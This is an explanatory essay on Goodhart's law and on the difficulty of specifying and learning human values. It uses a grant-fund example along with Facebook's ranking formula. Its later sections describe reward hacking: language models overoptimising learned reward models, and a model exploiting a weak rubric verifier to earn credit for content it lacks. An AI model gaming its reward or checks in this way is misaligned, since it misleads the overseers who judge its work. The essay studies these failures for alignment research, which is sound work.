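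Raz thought that some things should not be weighed against each other. Most people would be indignant if somebody offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. In his view, this is because refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being a companion, not because companionship is worth more. But a public fund can't always refuse such comparisons, since it may have to choose between a service that keeps couples together in old age and one that does something else. Chang similarly argues, against philosophers who think such comparisons are pointless, that people sometimes have to make them.

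Choosing a weight is therefore partly a policy decision, not just a measurement. The trustees could still check their past grant decisions for consistency. If they turned down one project because knowledge counted for too little and another because it counted for too much, they have a reason to reconsider one of those decisions, but they can't tell which one from their past decisions.

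## What happens when an imperfect definition is maximised

Suppose the trustees settle on weights and write down a target. They know it isn't quite right, but it has closely matched their own judgements of past grants. They then ask an assistant to search thousands of new proposals for the one with the highest score. The target may be badly wrong about that proposal even if it is right about ordinary ones, because the search picks out high scores whether they come from real value or from a mistake in the target.

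### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that any statistical pattern tends to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was discussing attempts to steer the economy through the money supply. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his sentence as the source of Goodhart's law, which people usually simplify to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

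*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pressure in government, evolution and artificial intelligence. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that some proxies never become harmful, and that searching harder doesn't always make the result worse.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four ways a measure can fail, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

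| Failure | Why it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is partly error, so a very high score is partly luck | The charity that comes top of 500 in a one-year trial does less well the next year |
| Extremal | The score follows value in the usual range but not beyond it | A childminder does more good with five children than with two, but not with thirty |
| Causal | The score and value go together, but raising the score doesn't raise value | Useful software libraries often have long manuals, so a fund pays for longer manuals and gets only padding |
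| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims manipulates the score | A maintainer writes a script to download his own library all night |

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) includes the best-known adversarial example, in which a governor of Delhi offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. That story may be a legend, but students really do raise their average grade by taking easier courses.

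The trustees can allow for luck by marking down every very high score, and they can test whether longer manuals help by paying for a few. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because there is no data on childminders with thirty children until a childminder takes on that many.

### Value plus error

The simplest case is

score = true value + error

Suppose the true values of proposals average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the errors average zero, also with a standard deviation of 10. Both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and are independent of each other. The best estimate of a proposal's true value is then

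average + (score − average) × value variance ÷ (value variance + error variance)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Here the two variances are equal, so on average half of any lead over the other proposals is real and half is luck.

| Proposals searched | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | True value of the best proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 61 | 65 |
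| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 82 |
| 1,000,000 | 119 | 84 | 99 |

As selection gets stronger, the gap between the winner's score and its value grows, but its value also keeps rising. Selection works here because the normal distribution has thin tails, so very large deviations are extremely rare. A score 60 points above average could come from an error of 60, or from 30 points of extra value and an error of 30. The second is about 8,000 times as likely, because a single deviation of 60 is much rarer than two deviations of 30 together.

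Some errors have heavy tails. If an analyst misplaces a decimal point or multiplies a tiny benefit by the wrong population, the score can be out by a factor of a thousand. Suppose every score overstates the true value by at least 10 points, and one in 100 overstate it by more than 100, one in 10,000 by more than 1,000 and one in a million by more than 10,000. The highest-scoring of a million proposals will then typically have a score of around 10,000 and a true value of about 50, the same as if the assistant had picked a proposal at random.

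| Score | Average true value of proposals with that score |
|---|---|
| 85 | 60 |
| 120 | 55 |
| 200 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 50 |

With these errors, the trustees would do better to fund a proposal that scored 85 than one that scored 1,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found the same contrast in a general model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. When errors follow the normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. When errors have a heavy tail of the same general kind as in this example, and that tail is heavier than the tail of the true values, the top scorers with higher scores tend to have lower value.

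How far to trust an extremely high score also depends on how common extremely high true values are compared with extremely large errors. If some careers do hundreds of times more good than others, as Todd thinks, such a score may well be genuine.

If the errors are independent of value, selection can become useless but not harmful, because a proposal with more value always has a better chance of winning. Selection becomes harmful when the worst proposals have the largest errors. That could easily happen if applicants exaggerate most when they have the most to hide.

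*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which more optimisation starts to do damage. The example partly supports this, since the trustees could check 1,000 past scores and probably miss the kind of error that decides a search of a million. The paper concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation, and suggests that the harmful case is plausibly the normal one. The second claim is less secure, because being unable to locate the point where damage starts doesn't show that it is close.

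*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves, without any assumption about tails, a limit on how much anyone can lose by choosing the top-scoring option. In simplified form, the loss is at most the amount by which the target understates the best option, plus the largest amount by which it overstates any option. Suppose the best proposal is worth 80 and scores 75, and no score is more than 10 points too high. The winner must score at least 75, so it is worth at least 65.

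Overstating a proposal's value is therefore more dangerous than understating it. If the target badly understates one good proposal, the assistant can still find another, but a single large overstatement anywhere on the list can determine which proposal it picks.

### Leaving something out

A target can also measure everything it mentions perfectly but leave out something that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. It describes the world as amounts of different goods, such as health, friendship and clean air. More of each is always better, but resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one means less of another. Each good has a minimum level it can't fall below. A machine is given a target that counts only some of the goods, and it keeps changing the world until it can't raise its score.

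They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every good missing from its target will be at its lowest possible level. Suppose the target includes health but not clean air. The machine would not stop while the air could still get dirtier, because it could pollute a little more, spend the resources this frees on health, and get a higher score.

This may not be a disaster, since the gain in health could outweigh the loss of clean air. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for conditions under which the result must be bad. The main one is that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than any standard we choose. If that is true, total value will end at or below any given level, however low, provided that at least one omitted good has a low enough floor for that level. It doesn't matter which goods the target leaves out or how the machine maximises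 it.

Neth (2026) gives a simple example in *Against Proxy Optimization*, in which only happiness (x) and beauty (y) matter and total value is x + y. Resources limit the world to combinations where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, so each extra unit of either uses more resources than the last. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A machine that maximises only happiness would instead reduce beauty as far as possible, so the outcome depends on how far beauty can fall.

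| Floor for beauty | Final happiness | Final beauty | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −5 | −0.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −100 | −95.68 |

Happiness can never rise above 4.33, however much the machine reduces beauty. The total can therefore fall as far as the floor allows, and losing the last 95 points of beauty adds almost nothing to happiness.

### Neth's conditions

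The table also shows why Neth is dissatisfied with the theorem. If the world starts with 2 units of each good and beauty can't fall below zero, the machine raises the total from 4 to 4.25. The floor prevents any harm, even though the theorem's main condition holds. The condition also excludes any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth finds this implausible, because a proxy can obviously fail even with such a limit.

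He proposes two conditions instead. "Minimal Balance" holds if, in the best possible world, at least one good that the target leaves out is above its floor. Maximising the target then can't produce that world, because it reduces every omitted good to its floor.

"Actual Balance", a stronger condition, holds if some omitted good is above its floor today and every possible world in which that good is at its floor is worse than the present one. When it holds, maximising the target eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would. In the example, a world that starts with 3 units of each good meets this condition, because its total is 6 and no world without beauty can exceed 4.25. A world that starts with 2 of each meets only Minimal Balance.

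Actual Balance is quite plausible for real targets. Suppose a ministry counts childcare places but not safety. Childcare today is reasonably safe, and no number of extra places would make up for making it as dangerous as possible. The condition also requires only an ordering of possible worlds, not exact amounts of value, and the ordering may leave some pairs undecided. Someone who thinks that wellbeing and knowledge have no exchange rate can therefore still accept it.

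Neth also compares the loss from maximising a bad target with the loss from finding a better one. Starting from 3 units of each good, maximising happiness, the proxy, leaves true value 1.75 lower than doing nothing would, and 2.39 lower than in the best possible world. If working out and measuring true value would use up more than 2.39 of it, people would do better to maximise the proxy. If they can also do nothing, they should prefer that here to either option.

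His more sweeping conclusion is that we usually can't write down everything we value, and that any simpler target will eventually fail. He thinks decision procedures that maximise some metric, including cost–benefit analysis and effective altruism, are therefore often self-defeating in the long run. However, his results describe where a process ends if it continues until no higher score is possible, but not how soon it gets there. A fund with £120,000 can't push any good down to its minimum. The argument is much stronger for a government that uses one metric for decades, or for a machine that could reshape a country.

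### Targets that nobody can game

In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is completely safe from gaming. They call a proxy "unhackable" if switching to an option with a higher proxy score can never lower the true value.

This requirement is very strict if the optimiser can choose lotteries between options. Suppose the trustees' target ranks the three applications correctly but gets the gaps between them wrong.

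| | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Childminder | 10 | 10 |
| Library | 6 | 2 |
| Mathematician | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between childminder and mathematician | 5 | 5 |

The coin toss scores higher than the library, but its true value is lower. Any library score other than exactly 6 would cause the same problem with some lottery. Skalse and colleagues proved this in general for a machine that can randomise freely. Unless the proxy or the true value is the same for every option, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all options, including lotteries, exactly as the true value does. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as meaning that essentially no unhackable pairs of proxy and true value exist.

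If the trustees must choose one application without using lotteries, the same target is unhackable, because it puts all three in the right order. Skalse and colleagues found that useful unhackable proxies always exist when the list of policies is finite. A hackable proxy can also be harmless in practice. Even with lotteries allowed, the childminder has the highest score in the table and is also the best choice.

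Cross and colleagues examine targets that include every good people care about but trade them off at the wrong rate. In their example, a machine runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It can serve many cheap meals or a few excellent ones. They prove that for every Pareto optimal combination of the two, some target that values both will lead there, including the combination with the most meals and no satisfaction. Such a target does guarantee that the machine won't waste food for no benefit. But including every good isn't enough to make the target safe, and the trustees have already found that a small change in weights can reverse their ranking.

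### How much a safe target must contain

If small mistakes can be so costly, how much would somebody have to write down to avoid them? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a lower limit for targets that judge a machine only by outcomes. For a target to be safe,

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r\* | The true value of each outcome, between −1 and 1 |
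| r̂ | The target's score for each outcome |
| I(r\*; r̂) | How many bits of information about the true values the target contains |
| p | The chance that a capable machine could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the situations it might face, for the outcome where this chance is highest |
| V† | The safety threshold: an average true value below this counts as a catastrophe |
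| V̄ | The average true value a capable machine produces by maximising the best target anyone could write without knowing what people value or how the world works |
| σ̄ | The standard deviation of the true value in that case |
| D(a ‖ b) | A measure of how different two biased coins are, if one lands heads with probability a and the other with probability b: a × log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) × log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) |

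Marklund and colleagues expect V̄ to be close to zero and much worse than the result of doing nothing useful. In their model, the danger comes from competence combined with the wrong target. A robot with random instructions for its joints would fall over and lie there harmlessly, but a superintelligent robot with a random target would rearrange the world to match it, and almost none of the possible arrangements would suit people.

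The factor 1 ÷ p is there because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If a shop has only one in every 1,000 products in stock, a shopping list must name about 1,000 acceptable products before the shopper can expect to find one. Similarly, a safe target must identify enough good outcomes that the machine can reach one of them in whatever situation it faces, and identifying each one takes information.

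In an invented example where V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in 1,000, the target needs at least 2,300 bits, which the trustees could supply in a few pages. If p is one in a billion, it needs at least 2.3 billion bits. Even at one bit per verdict, a trustee who gave a verdict every minute, day and night, would need more than 4,000 years to supply them. Marklund and colleagues think real cases are worse. They estimate that specifying one outcome for a machine that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and that a safe target might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

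The proof assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning one tells you nothing about any other. Human values aren't like that, since someone who knows that a nurse does good work in Leeds can be fairly confident about a nurse in York. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and everything within a group has the same value. The limit then depends on the chance of reaching a group rather than a single outcome.

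This could change the answer completely, because if a machine had an even chance of reaching some group of outcomes, the limit in the example would fall to less than 5 bits. Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, in which case a group is no easier to reach than one of its members. That seems right for groups of nearly identical outcomes. It is less convincing for a broad group such as "the power stays on", although the members of that group would differ in value, since a machine could keep the power on in terrible ways. The dispute resembles the one between McDowell and his critics. A moderate amount of information may be enough if valuable outcomes share a pattern that a learner can pick up. Otherwise, the target needs something more like a list.

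The theorem also assumes that the machine has a perfect model of its world and always finds the highest score. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a less powerful optimiser can do better than an uninformed one even when its target contains very little information.

### One misjudged state

Cross and colleagues reach an equally bleak result by counting mistakes. In one of their models, the world has a finite number of possible states, each with a true value between 0 and 1. No state has a true value of 1, and the values are not all the same. Researchers test the machine's target and accept it if it gives the wrong value for no more than a certain share of the states. Cross and colleagues call a target catastrophic if a powerful enough optimiser pursuing it will end up in the worst state, and they prove that such a target can pass whenever the test allows even one mistake.

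The proof starts with the true values and changes only the score of the worst state, raising it to 1. The resulting target is wrong about only that state, but that state now has the highest score. The paper's example is a railway junction where a machine controls two sets of points.

| Junction | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
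| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

With 20 sets of points there would be over a million states, and a target could be correct for 99.9999 per cent of them and still cause a crash.

The test tolerates more mistakes in a target when there are more perfect states, meaning outcomes people would be entirely happy with. If ten states had a true value of 1, a catastrophic target would normally have to be wrong about all ten as well as the worst state, since otherwise the optimiser might choose one of the perfect states.

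The test measures how often the target is wrong but not by how much. If the researchers could guarantee that no score at the junction was off by more than 0.1, the collision could score at most 0.1 and the machine would never choose it. So the trouble comes from large errors that a test can miss because they are rare. But guaranteeing this would mean checking every state, and for the fund's billion possible packages that is no easier than judging them all directly.

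Proving that a bad target can exist also doesn't show that one is likely. Cross and colleagues think the target in one of their proofs is not particularly natural, and expect that under a strict test the most natural targets will serve people well, but their results don't show how likely a catastrophic one is. Suppose a million states have true values from 0 up to 0.9, and half of them are worthless. If the target scores every state correctly except one, picked at random, which gets a random score between 0 and 1, the chance that a worthless state comes top is about 5 per cent. But if 10,000 randomly picked states, or 1 per cent of them, get random scores, one of those states will almost certainly come top, and there is an even chance that it will be worthless.

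To work out the risk for a real machine, researchers would need to know which mistakes its training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues note some evidence that training favours simple patterns, but they can't yet turn this into a probability. Mistakes also aren't random if other people can profit from them, as the operators of a popular website discovered.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

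Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the wellbeing of the community, but the system maximises only revenue and engagement. If none of the four can fall below zero, the best balance in their example has 5 units of each, for a total of 20. The system ends with about 7 units each of revenue and engagement and no variety or wellbeing, for a total of about 14.

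Facebook tried to avoid something like this in January 2018. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people. He cited research suggesting that contact with friends is better for people than passively reading or watching videos, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. The company was giving up some of the time it could sell to advertisers for something closer to social value. It may also have had commercial reasons. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that staff had been worried about a fall in comments and other activity during 2017, citing documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had copied.

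To put the aim into practice, Facebook needed a formula. According to the Journal, an internal points system gave

- 1 point for a like
- 5 points for another reaction, such as "love" or "angry", or for sharing a post without adding any text
- 30 points for a substantial comment, message or share.

Before Facebook adjusted the points for how the people involved were connected, a photograph with 200 likes earned 200 points and a post that provoked ten long, angry comments earned 300.

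Facebook's own researchers found that the new ranking had unhealthy effects on news and politics, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among the posts people shared. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change rewarded attacks on opponents. One party in Poland said the change had led it to go from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative. The Washington Post later reported that company data scientists had confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news.

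In 2020 Facebook stopped using predictions of how widely people would share a post to rank posts about health and politics. According to an internal note quoted by the Journal, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend this to other subjects if it meant much less interaction. That September the company also cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. The Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were just as active.

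Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to find and reduce such problems. A spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and said research showed that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The spokesman's reply is a fair answer to the claim that the formula caused polarisation, which leaked documents couldn't establish anyway, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that the formula rewarded posts its designers didn't want.

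At least two of Manheim and Garrabrant's failures seem to have occurred. Long comments may be a good sign of a meaningful conversation between friends, but rewarding comments also rewards whatever else makes people write them, which is a causal failure. There was also an adversarial failure when the parties changed their posts to suit the ranking. But the process never reached the end state the theorems describe, because employees could see the problems and the company could change the weights.

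## Learning the target from human judgements

Facebook's staff wrote their formula by hand, and it rewarded posts they didn't want. Instead of writing a formula, the trustees could judge a few thousand pairs of proposals, train a computer program to predict their choices, and have their assistant search for the proposal that the program scores highest. Companies already train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in much this way. If people's judgements follow a learnable pattern, the program might capture it even though nobody can state it.

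### From comparisons to a score

People usually find it easier to say which of two proposals is better than to give each one a mark. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns such comparisons into scores:

chance that a judge prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B) ÷ β))

β (beta) describes how erratic the judges are. With β at 1, two options with equal scores each win half the time, and an option that scores one point more wins about 73 per cent of the time.

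Suppose judges prefer the childminder to the library in 73 of 100 comparisons, and the library to the mathematician in another 73 of 100. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit these results. The formula then predicts that judges would prefer the childminder to the mathematician in 88 of 100 comparisons, though nobody has compared the two. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would fit equally well, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

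The formula always produces a ranking or a tie, even when the judges have neither in mind. If they vote in a circle, as Amy, Bill and Cara did, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the three applications look equally good.

A gap in scores also measures how reliably people choose one option over another, which is different from how much better that option is. Suppose 99 of 100 judges prefer the childminder with a £50 box of toys to the same childminder without it. Their scores would then differ by 4.6 points, more than twice the gap between the childminder and the mathematician. If the judges still preferred the childminder with the toys to the library in only 73 of 100 comparisons, no set of scores would fit all their choices.

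To score proposals that nobody has compared, developers train a reward model, a program that reads a proposal and returns a number. They adjust the model until the formula, applied to its numbers, makes the judges' recorded choices as likely as possible.

They then optimise against it. The simplest method is to have a language model write, say, 1,000 answers to a question and keep the one that scores highest. Another is reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the usual safeguard, a penalty that grows as the model's answers move away from those it gave before this training. They explain that the safeguard is needed because a single number can't record everything people care about. A valid proof and a convincing fake may get the same score,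 and training then favours whichever is easier to produce.

### Values and mistakes

Even with unlimited data, it is unclear what the program has learned. A man might play a phone game for three hours a day because he values it more than anything else he could be doing, or because he has poor self-control, even though he would rather be with his children. His behaviour is the same in both cases, but a machine designed to help him should do opposite things.

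*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this problem is. It models a person as a reward function, which specifies how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching the man for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even for an observer who can already predict everything he will do.

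Scientists normally choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The man is perfectly rational, and values doing exactly what he does.
- He is perfectly anti-rational, and hates doing exactly what he does.
- He values nothing, and simply behaves this way.

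They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour, and these three contain little more than that. A sensible account of his values and weaknesses has to contain more. There is also an account about as long as the sensible one in which he wants the opposite of everything and always acts against his own wishes.

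The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the sensible account was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim only that their result holds for reasonable languages, which nobody has defined precisely. But it would be odd to rely on the choice of programming language to discover what someone values.

Asking the trustees for judgements raises the same problem, since an answer is behaviour too. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that judges make random mistakes but usually choose the better option. If the trustees consistently favour proposals with a photograph of a child on the front, the reward model will score proposals higher for having one. The comparisons can't show that this is a bias, so anyone who thinks it is has to add that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions "normative assumptions".

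They answer their own argument by saying that people already share many of these assumptions. We constantly judge one another to be tired, tempted or misinformed, and we often agree. Armstrong later gives the example of clickbait, which is roughly something people are likely to click on but don't really want to see. Nobody could identify it from a record of clicks alone, but programmers can label examples quite well because they interpret other people's behaviour much as those people do themselves. This seems a good answer for ordinary cases, but it helps less where programmers and users have different ideas of a good life, or where a search produces something that nobody's assumptions were made for.

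### Learning a value or defining it

In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong objects to the idea that a reward model is an imperfect instrument for measuring something that already exists. He compares two questions. The first is whether a teapot orbits the Sun between Earth and Mars, which has a definite answer even if nobody ever finds it. The second is who won the football match between England and Argentina at the 1986 World Cup. Argentina officially won, but Diego Maradona scored their first goal with his hand. We already know everything relevant about the match, so if somebody still asks who really won, we can only answer by deciding what we mean by winning.

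Armstrong thinks human values are more like the football match. On this view, a procedure for learning them is a definition of them. Trustees who spend two minutes on each pair of proposals define value differently from trustees who spend a day visiting the applicants, and asking parents to judge instead would give a third definition. More data would make each program better at predicting its own judges but wouldn't show which judges to use.

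A moral realist, who believes that there are facts about value independent of anyone's opinion, could reject the comparison with football. Armstrong replies that the realist still has no satisfactory definition of the true values, and that it is very hard to make a procedure converge on something undefined. The sensible question is whether the procedure is a good definition, which the trustees can ask without settling whether moral realism is true. They would have to put the procedure through the same five tests as any other definition.

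### Barnett's argument

Language models made the first test, agreement with considered judgements, look much easier to pass. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should change people's minds about how hard it is to specify human values. He was writing about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of very capable AI, and particularly about its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

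In one of Yudkowsky's essays, somebody wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building. A machine that takes this literally could grant the wish by throwing her out of the building. The person also wanted her alive and unburned, among many other things they didn't think to mention. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, usually interpreted such requests as people meant them and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good and use its answer as an adequate "human value function", about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement.

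Barnett claimed that MIRI had described two difficulties, writing down the right target and getting a machine to pursue it, and that the first now looked much smaller. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, would struggle to predict what people would approve of. He had emphasised the complexity of wishes because a complicated target is harder to build into a machine's preferences than a simple one. Barnett answered that this missed his point, which was about having a function that people could consult openly. A system might contain an excellent model of human values and still lie about it or stay silent.

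Others in the discussion tried to identify the disagreement. One suggested that a programmer could now specify a complicated target in a short instruction, "call GPT and ask it what's good". Another objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks that solves the problem. The comparison is a little unfair to Barnett, because a language model can read all the documents and answer thousands of questions an hour, while a stranger on the phone would be slow and know nothing about the decision.

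But the stranger and the language model would share a weakness. Vojta Kovarik, who also took part, said the difficulty had always been to get values that hold up when a powerful system optimises for them much harder. A judge who was wrong about only one proposal in a million would serve a fund well, but a wide enough search could still pick that proposal, as at the railway junction.

Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement, since Yudkowsky's essay asked only for the judgements an ordinary person would make. That is a fair reply about the essay, and it also seems right that a language model could replace an average committee member in choosing from a shortlist. But no committee has ever had to withstand a search through a billion proposals for ones it would approve, so the adequate performance of committees is little evidence about whether the same judgement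 could safely serve as a target.

The evidence of agreement also has limits. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a research brief, reports a 2025 study by Khan and colleagues of surveys used to find out which cultures' values a language model shares. In some cases the apparent values came from the design of the survey rather than from the model. Agreement about the burning building therefore doesn't show that a model has a settled view about the childminder and the mathematician, or that such a view would be right.

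### An experiment with a stand-in for people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far an optimiser can push a learned target before the results get worse. Asking people to judge every stage of training would be very expensive, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on these labels as proxies. Then they optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

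The gold score rose at first, then reached a peak and fell, while the proxy's score kept going up. For the method of writing n answers and keeping the best, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones. α (alpha) is how quickly the score improves at first, and β here is how quickly the damage builds up. For this method, d² is the natural logarithm of n minus (n − 1) ÷ n. The table uses invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β.

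| Answers searched | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these values, the best stopping point is about 1,400 answers. A search of around 200 billion would give an answer no better than one picked at random, if the formula still held at that size. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted the results for 60,000, which is good evidence that the formula does more than fit the data used to choose it.

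Larger proxies and those trained on more comparisons did better, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original answers worked no better than stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. The fall in the gold score shows that the proxy's errors weren't just independent, normally distributed noise, which would have slowed the score's rise but not reversed it.

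The experiment measured how far a learned target differs from the gold model whose judgements it was trained on. The gold model was trained on people's comparisons, so even a perfect copy of it would have had all its mistakes.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how many comparisons a given amount of optimisation needs. They proved that, in a simplified model, the average improvement is at most

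σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ (sigma) is how much the true values vary, K is how far the optimiser may move from its starting behaviour, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If σ and p are both 1 and K is large, the improvement is at most 3.9 with 1,000 comparisons and at most 5.4 with a million, so making a thousand times as many comparisons raises the limit by less than 40 per cent.

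The model assumes, like Marklund and colleagues' first theorem, that the values of different answers are independent. Real reward models can generalise across answers, but Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained some on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger model. They advise letting the optimiser search harder only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows. A few thousand judgements can therefore support a modest search for the fund, but a much wider search would need far more judgements than the trustees could ever make.

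### Written rubrics

Many developers now train language models on written rubrics, especially for open-ended questions in fields such as medicine. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, with a weight for each item. Another language model, the verifier, checks which items an answer satisfies, and the answer's score is their share of the total weight. If the trustees gave 3 points for explaining what would happen without the grant, 2 for naming the users and 1 for a realistic budget, a proposal that did only the first two would score 5 out of 6. People can read a rubric and argue about it, which they can't do with a reward model.

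In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics are also harder to exploit. They trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong verifier. Three of the best models of early 2026 then checked the same answers against the same rubrics. The table shows how often all three rejected an item that the verifier had just begun to credit.

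| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, a growing share of the apparent progress was false. On a separate medical test, the model trained with it improved for 200 steps, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier kept improving to the end. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a requirement, credited an answer with claims it didn't contain, or accepted material that was only roughly on topic.

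Training with the strong verifier didn't solve the whole problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who assessed overall quality preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most rubric items were about whether something was present, and a longer answer can satisfy more of them. Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis backed by correlations. These results are what we would expect when a target omits something people value.

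All the judges in this experiment were language models too, although they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with one another. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly compares a training judge with a stronger one, and points out that a judge with a constant bias can't make one curve rise while the other falls. A growing gap is therefore fairly good evidence of exploitation, even if neither judge is right about quality.

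Researchers are trying several remedies. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They measured how likely the trained model was to give the same answers without the rubric as it gave with it. Under the weak verifiers, this measure stopped improving at about the time real quality did, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of rubric items at each training step. This should make it harder to exploit any one item, but it can't supply an item that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for faults in the rubric and repairs them before training starts, which might supply missing items as long as somebody recognises what is missing.

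### Reasons in place of preferences

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that preference data record what somebody chose but not why. Someone may put work before family out of ambition or because of pressure from a boss, and the data would look the same. A recommendation system that learns from clicks can't distinguish addiction from enjoyment. When people disagree about free speech, a list of preferences shows that they rank it differently but omits each side's reasons, which the other side could answer.

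AI companies publish principles for their models in ordinary language. Writing values down this way keeps some of the reasons behind people's judgements. Edelman and colleagues think it is too loose, because any slogan can count as a value and vague principles must be constantly revised as new cases arise.

They propose "thick models of value". Philosophers call words such as "cruel" and "honest" thick because they describe an action as well as evaluating it, whereas "good" and "bad" mainly evaluate. A thick model would restrict what can count as a value, to separate lasting commitments from fads and cravings. It would also record how values support one another and which norms people hold together as a group. Suppose a trustee prefers the childminder because small children need someone who knows them well. A reward model would record only the preference, while a thick model would record the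 reason, which also counts against a nursery whose staff change every month.

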